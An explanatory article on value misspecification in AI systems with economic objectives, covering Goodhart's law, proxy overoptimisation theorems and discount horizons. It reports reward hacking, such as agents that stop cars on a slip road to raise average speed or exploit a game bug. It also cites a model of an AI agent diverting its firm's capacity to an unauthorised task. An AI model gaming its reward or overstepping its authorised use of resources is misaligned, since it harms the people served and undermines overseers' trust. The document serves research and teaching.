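# Value misspecification in AI systems that pursue economic objectives over long horizons

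## What does it mean to give an AI the wrong economic objective?

Value misspecification occurs when the target people set for an AI system differs from what the people concerned value, in a way that changes which actions look best. Economic targets such as profit, output or cost per unit are especially prone to it because each captures only part of what people want. The problem is older than AI, and economists and management scholars described it in central banks and insurance offices half a century ago.

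An imaginary clinic has £1 million a year and two services. A walk-in visit for a minor complaint costs £25, and a year of diabetes care costs £500. The health authority that runs the clinic wants its patients to be well, but it gives the budget to an AI system with the instruction to treat as many patients per pound as possible. Walk-in visits are cheaper, so the system moves all the money to them. This treats 40,000 people, if that many turn up, compared with 21,000 under an even split, but it leaves the diabetic patients with no care.

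The health authority is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. An objective is the quantity a system tries to increase. Ideally, the authority would want the system to increase true utility, which is how good an outcome is by everything the people concerned value. Nobody can write that down in full, so the authority supplied a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in, which in this case is patients per pound. The system's policy is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation, such as how to split next month's money given this month's waiting lists.

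Suppose a year of diabetes care does as much good as 30 walk-in visits. If each visit counts as one unit of good, £1,000 buys 40 units at the walk-in desk and 60 in the diabetes service, so the proxy ranks the worse option first. If a year of care did only as much good as ten visits, £1,000 would buy 20 units in the diabetes service, and the same proxy would rank the better option first. Only the first case is value misspecification, because a proxy can leave out a great deal and still rank the options correctly.

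Two more terms concern time. The horizon is how far into the future consequences count, and the discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each further step. If r₀ is this year's score, r₁ next year's and so on, a system with a horizon of H years maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H.

Diabetes does much of its damage to eyes, kidneys and feet over many years. If an AI system plans over ten years, a result in year ten counts for about 35 per cent of its full value with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, and about 90 per cent with a γ of 0.99. But discounting applies only to outcomes in the objective, and one that counts patients treated leaves out the loss of a foot, whenever it happens.

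A sensible authority might choose such a target partly because a learning algorithm needs a number to improve and frequent updates to that number. Takings and patient counts are available daily, pounds can be compared across departments, and the accounts office already collects the figures. Well-being lacks these advantages. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of engineers who want a recommender system to improve users' well-being but settle for clicks or watch-time.

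This can be a reasonable bargain. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, states the terms as an inequality. Let c be the cost of finding and maximising true utility u, and let s* be the state of the world that maximising the proxy leads to. Paying c is worthwhile only if

c ≤ max u(s) − u(s*),

where the right-hand side is the utility lost by settling for the proxy. The awkward part is that a designer who could calculate that loss would already know most of what the proxy was meant to save the trouble of finding out.

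### How an economic measure misses what people value

There are at least five ways for it to happen.

- The measure omits an attribute, something people value that the objective does not mention. Patients per pound has no term for whether the patient recovered.
- It weights attributes wrongly. A traffic controller that counts both travel time and carbon emissions, but charges too little for emissions, will buy small savings in time with a lot of fuel.
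- It tracks something merely correlated with value. Watch-time often goes with enjoying a video service, and also with being unable to put it down.
- It counts willingness to pay. A booking system that sells appointments to the highest bidder puts a rich patient's sore throat ahead of a poor patient's chest pain.
- It ignores costs to outsiders. The clinic discharges people early, and the hospital down the road pays for the emergency readmissions.

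Neth divides proxies into three kinds, based on omission, wrong weights and mere correlation, and these apply to any measure, economic or not. Pan and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the kind of proxy matters. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them, and scored the agents on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents' models grew larger. This happened with one of the four rewards that used wrong weights, three of the four that measured the right concept by the wrong quantity, and the one that covered only part of the road network.

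Nine hand-built cases are too few to rank the errors by how dangerous they are, and the categories overlap. For example, an epidemic policy that ignores political cost falls under wrongly measured concepts in this scheme, though political cost looks like an omitted attribute.

Economists have a serious argument for willingness to pay as an objective, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). If markets are perfectly competitive and people can trade everything they care about, including effects on third parties, trade ends at a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. That point also maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which each person's weight depends on what they owned at the start. A system that allocates by price uses those same weights.

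Under a companion theorem, society can reach any final distribution it likes by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade. The objection to price is therefore an objection to the starting distribution. Where that distribution is unequal and nobody has corrected it, the amount people will pay for something is a poor measure of how much they need it.

### Failing the principal and harming everyone else

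Some of these errors hurt the principal. The health authority wanted healthy patients and would be dismayed to learn what happened to the diabetics. But it might not care at all about the cost of the neighbouring hospital's readmissions.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from the data to avoid racial bias. The program still reproduces the bias because it picks up names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race, so it is not directly aligned with Ted's goals. In another, Mark builds a recommender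 to maximise engagement on a social network. It succeeds, but political polarisation rises steeply, and Mark carries on. The recommender is directly aligned with Mark's goals but not socially aligned, because it harms other people.

Korinek and Balwit later return to the recommender, but this time Mark is dismayed, which makes the case a failure of direct alignment. The software is identical in both versions, so the kind of failure depends on what the operator wanted. This also affects who can fix it. A dismayed operator has every reason to correct the objective and mainly needs help with the engineering. Korinek and Balwit look to law, social norms and regulation for social alignment because an operator who is content with the system has no such reason to change it.

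Profit can be the true objective for one party and only a proxy for another. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a firm whose owner wants profit and whose AI agent values profit plus its score on an unauthorised task. The agent diverts capacity to that task until the business income lost on the next unit equals the gain in score. The owner cannot change the agent's reward rule or police how it uses its capacity, and can only choose how much capacity to give it. Because profit is the owner's true utility in this model, the owner would have no complaint about an agent that pursued profit faithfully. The firm's workers, customers and neighbours still might, because profit is only a proxy for what matters to them.

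### Goodhart, Kerr and the incomplete contract

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply because they wanted to control inflation and could not set it directly. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

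According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, the first reference to Goodhart's law is in one of his papers for the conference. Goodhart has described the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in its more familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

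A regularity can collapse when people react to its use. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model this for scoring algorithms like those that allocate consumer credit. In the simplest version, the score puts weight β on some feature of an applicant, and exaggerating that feature by an amount a costs the applicant ca²/2 and adds βa to the score. The applicant exaggerates until a little more would cost as much as it gains, at a = β/c, and the score comes out too high by β²/c. Doubling the weight on a feature therefore quadruples the error. A lender who knows c can subtract the error in advance, but applicants still have the same reason to exaggerate, and they bear the cost with no net gain in score.

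The clinic's diabetes service can lose its funding even if the patients and doctors are honest.

A similar idea appeared in management theory in the same year. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updates a 1975 article and takes its cases mostly from organisations. An insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained only when they received too little, so new staff soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 for a finding of incapacity and $125 for a finding of competence. Of 598 proceedings in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr gives no comparison with a place that pays the same fee for either finding, so we can't tell how much the difference in fees contributed.

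Boettger and Greer (1994) disputed Kerr's thesis in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be the wise way to do it. They may be right, but the arrangement depends on someone pursuing the unrewarded goal, which an employee might do but an algorithm that optimises only the reward cannot. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) uses examples from health care to show that algorithms which learn to predict a badly measured stand-in can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale.

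Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would fix an agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts fall well short of that because the people who draft them cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court could not verify some of the terms. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecification normal and only sometimes a result of bad engineering.

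One example from earlier work on AI safety is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it. The worker's written contract doesn't mention vases either, but law, custom and the prospect of losing the job supply an implied term against breaking them. Adding a list of such terms to the robot's reward wouldn't solve the problem, because the right action changes if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, and again if the vase is sacred.

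Contract theory also gives the clinic a reason to be cautious about strong rewards. When an agent has one task the principal can measure and another the principal cannot, a strong reward for the measurable task draws effort away from the other, so a weaker reward may serve the principal better.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts incomplete contracting among the economic frameworks still used in alignment research, but one of the comparison's assumptions fits language models less well. The box-carrying robot has no information except its reward. A language model in charge of a clinic's budget was trained on a great deal of text about what clinics are for, so it may have information that its instructions leave out. Experiments are needed to determine whether it acts on that information when doing so would lower its score.

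In every case so far, the objective itself is wrong, so a system that pursues it perfectly still does harm. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right, but the system learns the wrong goal during training and competently pursues it in new situations.

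## Why can pursuing a useful measure harder leave people worse off?

Pursuing a proxy often helps at first, while there is waste to remove. It does harm later, when each further gain requires reducing something the proxy leaves out. Researchers call continuing past that point overoptimisation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a model of overoptimisation that is simple enough to prove results about.

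In the model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. True utility U rises with every attribute, and so does a constraint function C. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its minimum. The limit on C means that people cannot have as much as they like of everything. The principal gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the system moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

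Theorem 1 shows that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would reduce the cost without changing the proxy, which does not include that attribute. That would leave room to raise an attribute the proxy does include, which would raise the proxy. The supposed final state would then not have the highest proxy value. This is why the clinic's diabetes service loses its whole budget.

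Whether that outcome is bad depends on how much the omitted attributes matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate a bad case with a system that ranks posts on a social platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and true utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² may not exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

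Suppose that no attribute can go below 0 and that the platform starts with a plain chronological feed at (2, 2, 6, 6), where diversity and well-being are high. If C and D fall together, the system passes through these states:

| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| True utility at its peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
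| True utility back where it began | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting state uses only 80 of the 100 units of budget, so at first the system can raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, it has to trade diversity and well-being for further gains. The early trades are good ones. When diversity (C) is at 6 and revenue (A) is at 3.74, giving up a little diversity yields 1.6 times as much revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and by (7, 7, 1, 1) a unit of diversity yields about a seventh of a unit of revenue. The last step raises the proxy by 1 per cent but lowers true utility by 12 per cent. Because the proxy rises throughout, a manager who watches only the proxy would miss this loss.

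With this starting point and constraint, maximising any two of the four attributes ends at the same 14.1, so choosing different measures would not have helped.

### When trades turn bad

Theorem 2 generalises the example. If, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact, then maximising any proxy that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

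A compact set includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Here, this means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually running out of budget or reaching a point where utility falls below u. The condition usually holds where people benefit less from the tenth unit of something than from the first, or where the tenth unit takes more of the budget to provide.

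The proof resembles the earlier one. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among feasible states with utility of at least u. If an attribute the proxy omits can be reduced in that state, shifting a little of its resources to an attribute the proxy includes raises the proxy further. The proxy's maximum must therefore lie among states with utility below u.

Neth gives a case where compactness fails. Two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 5, and true utility is x + 2y. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so a system that maximises y alone does no harm.

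Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under further assumptions, regular updates to the proxy or a rule against changing the omitted attributes can prevent the decline.

### Does the world end up worse than it started?

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his main example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Maximising the proxy drives y to 0 and x to about 4.25, so true utility also ends at about 4.25.

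If the world starts at (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2), true utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are slightly better off than they would be without the system. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is not the reason for the difference.

The floor protects people in the second case. If beauty could fall to −1, true utility would end at about 3.3, and if beauty could fall to −10, it would end at about −5.7. Theorem 2 therefore describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, which they may not be in practice. Once a clinic provides no diabetes care, it cannot cut that care further, though its patients' health can still get much worse.

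The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. For such a function, some utility threshold is low enough that every state meets it. The set in the theorem is then the whole feasible region, which extends downwards without end and so is not compact. Neth gives an example by passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes its values between 0 and 1. This changes the scale of utility but not the ranking of states. Maximising x still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but the condition now fails.

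He proposes two conditions about balance instead. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state with the highest possible true utility keeps at least one attribute that the proxy omits above its floor. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome (Theorem 1), though the result may still be better than the starting state, as it is from (2, 2).

Actual Balance is a stricter condition. It holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then leave people worse off than they began. The condition holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6 and no state without beauty has utility above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). It requires only that people can rank states, not that they can measure how much better one is than another.

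Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can occur without it. The social platform doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, because the state (5.8, 5.8, 0, 5.8) has no diversity but a utility of 17.3, higher than the starting 16. The same holds if well-being is zero instead of diversity. Utility still fell to 14.1 because the platform lost both diversity and well-being. A weaker condition covers this case by requiring only that the current state be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors together.

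Whether people end up worse off depends on how much of what is good about the present relies on things nobody measures. In a clinic that works reasonably well, much of it probably does. In a badly run clinic, which is closer to Neth's (2, 2), a crude target might leave patients better off even if the system pursues it to the end. These results don't show how quickly the decline comes, because the model places almost no restriction on the path the system takes.

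### Four ways for a measure to fail

In the budget model, proxies fail because attributes compete for resources. This competition can also break a correlation between a proxy and what people value. Neth points out that Theorem 1 still applies if people care only about x and the proxy is y. The system puts all its resources into y, and x falls to its minimum, however closely the two have moved together in the past.

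Measures also fail for other reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from choosing the option with the highest score when scores contain error. Suppose the true values of some options have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, both normally distributed. An option that scores 10 points above average is only 8 points better on average, because high scores tend to include positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and treats this failure as the easiest of the four to overcome because Bayes' rule corrects for the error. With errors like these, the top-scoring option is still the best choice, but its score tends to overstate its value.

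Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. A clinic might find that cutting appointments from 20 minutes to 15 does patients no harm. It would learn little from this about two-minute appointments, in which a patient can barely describe the problem. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. The platform's decline after (5, 5, 5, 5) fits this description.

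Causal failure occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which is about language models trained to score highly with a learned scoring model, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the scoring model may learn to reward length. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

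Adversarial failure requires someone to game the measure. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, loan applicants do this by exaggerating whatever the lender's score rewards. The AI system itself can also manipulate the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its 2022 experiments too weak to do this, and warned that the trends it measured might not hold for models that could.

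### How the size of errors decides the harm

Regressional failure looks mild in the example above because extreme errors are very rare under a normal curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out what happens when errors follow other distributions. The measure is M = G + ξ, where G is an option's true value and ξ is the error. Pursuing the measure harder means keeping a smaller fraction of the options, those with the highest M.

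An option with an enormous score is either enormously good or the subject of an enormous error. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls away. Under a normal curve, a value ten standard deviations from the average practically never occurs. Under a power law, extreme values are rare but do turn up. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main cases come out as follows:

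| True value | Error | Expected true value under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Capped | Exponential | Rises, then stays level |
| Capped | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all the options |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| No floor | Tail thickest for the worst options | Can fall without limit |

The third row falls because, among the selected options, higher scores go with lower true value. Suppose an option needs a score of at least 10 to be selected. An option with a true value of 0 then needs an error of at least 10, and one with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under a power law, the average amount by which errors exceed a minimum is proportional to that minimum. If that amount is half the minimum, the errors average 15 and 13.5, so the option worth 0 scores 15 on average and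 the option worth 1 scores 14.5.

Selecting strictly on a measure can be counterproductive even when the measure correlates strongly with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, with power-law errors and a correlation of 0.9, this can happen when selection is stricter than the top 49 per cent of options. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their formula implies that the measure remains informative until selection is stricter than roughly one in 50 billion.

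If errors are independent of true value, strict selection in the capped case is at worst no better than picking at random. The last row of the table covers errors that depend on true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, so a check of averages and spreads would find nothing wrong. But the errors have a slightly thicker tail for worse options. As selection gets stricter, more of the selected options are those with the thickest-tailed errors, and the expected true value falls without limit. As with Theorem 2, the fall is unlimited only if true value has no lower bound.

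Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, look more closely at dependence between true value and the measure's error. They call a failure benign if the measure gradually stops being informative but true value keeps rising. This happens when true value and the error are both normally distributed and true value varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. In a second case, large errors tend to accompany low true value, and the error follows a power law with exponent b. Expected true value then shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹ as the required score m rises. Doubling the required score cuts expected true value to a quarter if b is 3, and to a sixteenth if b is 5.

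A higher b means a thinner tail, so thinner tails do more damage in this case, the reverse of the pattern with independent errors. To predict the damage, one therefore has to know both how large the errors can get and whether the large errors fall on the bad options.

Pursuing a useful measure harder may leave people worse off because an economic system's decisions can change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to like whatever it has shown. The designers' test gave the user's own taste the same weight as 50 past recommendations, but its true weight was only 5. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score and the user's real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest test score had a satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that was best for the user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang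 present this result as suggestive, and it comes from one simulation with parameters they chose.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) use this mathematics in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that severe failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that there should therefore be a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The second claim is well supported, since finding the turning point requires knowing the errors that the designer cannot see. The first is weaker because it depends on the tails of the error distribution for real objectives, which Majka and El-Mhamdi list as still to be measured.

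### Sudden drops in trained agents

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested what happens when agents become more capable while a flawed reward stays the same. Theirs was an early systematic study of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulation. In four of the five cases where true reward fell, it fell suddenly once networks passed a certain size and adopted a different strategy.

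The clearest example is a motorway junction where an agent controlled a few of the cars and a model of human drivers controlled the rest. The agent was meant to keep the average journey short, but it was rewarded for average speed. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge from the slip road, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Average speed rose because the far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, while the people in the stopped cars never completed their journeys. A stopped car lowers average speed only by its own small share, but it adds to the average journey time for as long as it waits.

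In the epidemic simulation, the agent chose among five levels of social distancing for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The proxy reward counted health and the economy but left out the political unpopularity of restrictions. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before intensive care units filled, which kept both illness and average restrictions low. They earned a lower true reward because it also counted how unpopular restrictions are when few people are visibly ill.

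Many people would call that good policy, and the insulin simulation raises a similar doubt. Its proxy was medical risk, and its true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient short of money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the safer treatment cost more overall. A doctor might well consider the proxy the better objective. So two of the five declines depend on whose utility is treated as the true reward, and the other three come from road traffic.

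Other forms of capability besides size also mattered. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More testing for infection in the epidemic simulation had a similar but smaller effect. In the Atari game, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

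The game also produced a harmless case. Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and picked up points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let it stay alive indefinitely without shooting.

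Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs for each agent. It was negative only for the junction with average speed as the proxy. In other cases, true reward fell as networks grew even though the two rewards were positively correlated, as one would expect from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations. Still, reward hacking was absent in pairs with a very high correlation and greatest in pairs with a negative one.

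Sudden changes are hard to catch by monitoring a system's trend, because the figures look healthy until the system switches strategy. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad strategies by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent, one detector scored 88.9 per cent on a motorway bottleneck task and 45.2 per cent on the epidemic task. Every detector they reported in full scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

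### Errors that do no harm

These agents were small networks trained from scratch in simulators. Language models have already learned a great deal of behaviour before their reward training begins, and this changes which reward errors matter. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that under policy gradient, the usual family of methods for this training, errors in the reward can be harmful, harmless or even helpful.

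The reason lies in how policy gradient works. The model produces each possible answer with some probability. In the simplest version of Shang and colleagues' analysis, training pushes an answer up or down at a rate of

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward).

Training makes an answer less likely if its reward is below average, so it usually doesn't matter whether that reward is slightly too low or far too low. Training also barely changes the probability of an answer the model almost never produces, so an error in that answer's reward has little effect. But in Shang and colleagues' proof, the longer training goes on, the rarer an answer must be for this protection to be guaranteed. This requirement tightens exponentially, so an error that is harmless in a short training run may matter in a longer one.

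The helpful errors are in the rewards for mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, and the formula pushes the mediocre answer up about 17 times as strongly as the best one. The model soon produces the mediocre answer nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the pushes are weak, and the best answer has become too rare for its probability to rise much. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the model moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

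They tested the idea by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. One version of the reward gave half marks for each instruction followed, and the other gave marks only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, half marks could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward could get it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where half marks succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

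In a further experiment, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and tested whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicted how much the language model improved. Accuracy usually predicted improvement better when they discounted errors that are harmless under their theory, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, and their theory assumes a single prompt and a model much simpler than real ones.

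The helpful errors are consistent with the results on overoptimisation because the best answer still gets the highest reward, and the errors change only how quickly training reaches it. In the clinic and on the social platform, the wrong outcome gets the highest score, so a system that reaches it faster does harm sooner.

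## Does planning further ahead make a wrong objective more harmful?

Planning further ahead can make a wrong objective more or less harmful, depending on whether the things it neglects eventually affect the measure being optimized. If they do, a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to protect them. Otherwise, a longer horizon offers no protection, and may lead the system to take harmful actions that improve the measure only after years.

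Imagine a factory whose yearly output equals its stock of working machinery multiplied by the share of effort that doesn't go on upkeep. With no upkeep, the stock shrinks by 10 per cent a year. With half the effort on upkeep, it holds steady. The owners tell an AI system to maximise total output and don't mention the machinery. Starting from a stock of 1, total output is:

| Horizon | No upkeep | Half the effort on upkeep |
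|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 years | 8.8 | 10.0 |

From year 17, maintaining the machinery yields more in total than neglecting it. A system with a 20-year horizon therefore maintains it, while a system with the same objective and a 10-year horizon lets it deteriorate.

The correction is incomplete if the horizon has a fixed end. When the system can change its policy from year to year, the best 20-year plan is to keep up the machinery for 13 years and then stop for the last seven. That yields 11.7 but leaves owners who expect to run the factory in year 21 with less than half the machinery.

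Now suppose the factory's machinery never wears out, but cleaning its waste water before it reaches a river would take half the effort. Cleaning would halve output, from 10 to 5 over ten years and from 20 to 10 over twenty. However far ahead the system plans, cleaning never raises output, because the state of the river doesn't affect it. Similarly, a longer horizon gives the clinic's system no reason to prevent diabetic patients' emergencies if another hospital pays for them. If the clinic had to pay, a far-sighted system would have some reason to prevent them.

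A longer horizon can also add harm. Suppose the factory could drain a neighbouring marsh and build an extension, which would reduce output by 3 units now and add 0.5 units a year. The extension loses half a unit over five years but gains 2 units over ten, so a system that plans five years ahead leaves the marsh alone, while one that plans ten years ahead drains it. Harms of this kind are one reason some researchers train systems to have short horizons.

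Lengthening an agent's planning horizon can first increase the harm and then reduce it. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can take a reward of 10 immediately or choose a path that gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent in that range chooses the path and incurs the later loss. A more short-sighted agent takes the 10 because it gives the later 50 too little weight, and a more far-sighted agent takes the 10 because the loss nearly cancels the gain.

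### How far ahead is far enough?

Many AI systems have no fixed end date and instead discount each later step by a further factor of γ. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on learning to plan, defines their effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, or the number of full-value steps that the whole discounted future is worth. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, and a γ of 0.99 gives 100. Steps beyond the effective horizon still count, and with a γ of 0.9 they carry about 35 per cent of the total weight.

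The effective horizon in real time depends on the length of a step as much as on the discount factor γ. A program that makes a decision every minute with a γ of 0.999 has an effective horizon of 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours.

In the factory, permanent upkeep is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and permanent neglect is worth 1/(1 − 0.9γ). Upkeep is worth more once γ exceeds 10/11, which is an effective horizon of 11 years. If the stock shrank by a fraction d each year instead, the effective horizon would have to exceed 1 + 1/d years, so slower damage takes a longer horizon to correct. For soil that loses 1 per cent of its fertility a year, the system would need an effective horizon of more than 101 years. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* states more generally that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

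Setting the discount factor γ close to 1 makes learning harder because it lengthens the horizon. In a simulated control task in *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard learning algorithm did best with a γ of about 0.99 and failed when the effective horizon went above 100 steps. Algorithms have changed since then, but long horizons also pose a statistical problem when data is limited. A longer horizon gives the system more possible policies to choose among, so it can more easily pick one that fits errors in the data.

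*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how the planning horizon affects systems that infer a reward from an expert's behaviour. An intermediate horizon gives the policy closest to the expert's, because a system with too short a horizon ignores consequences the expert cared about and one with too long a horizon overfits. *POMRL* similarly finds that the best horizon lengthens as the system gets more data. A designer with little data may therefore have good reason to choose a horizon shorter than the one people care about.

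### When a short-term measure replaces a distant outcome

Designers often leave γ unchanged and change the reward instead. If the outcome they want is five years away, they reward something that happens today and usually accompanies it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this in language models that people consult about relationships and difficult decisions. Raters compare two answers within a single session, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Any improvement in someone's life becomes clear only weeks or months later, if anyone checks. By then it is hard to tell which of many replies made the difference, so training relies on frequent, available signals such as approval and engagement.

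Lengthening the horizon doesn't undo this substitution, because a system that maximises engagement over ten years is still maximising engagement.

Medical researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. Clinical trials use surrogates when the outcome itself is costly, invasive or slow to observe (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*). Surrogates can work well. The US Food and Drug Administration approves some drugs early based on a surrogate, and *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) cites a case where long-term studies then confirmed a survival benefit.

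In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate measure that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are abnormal heart rhythms. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced these arrhythmias, and patients who had them were more likely to die of heart disease. Follow-up trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

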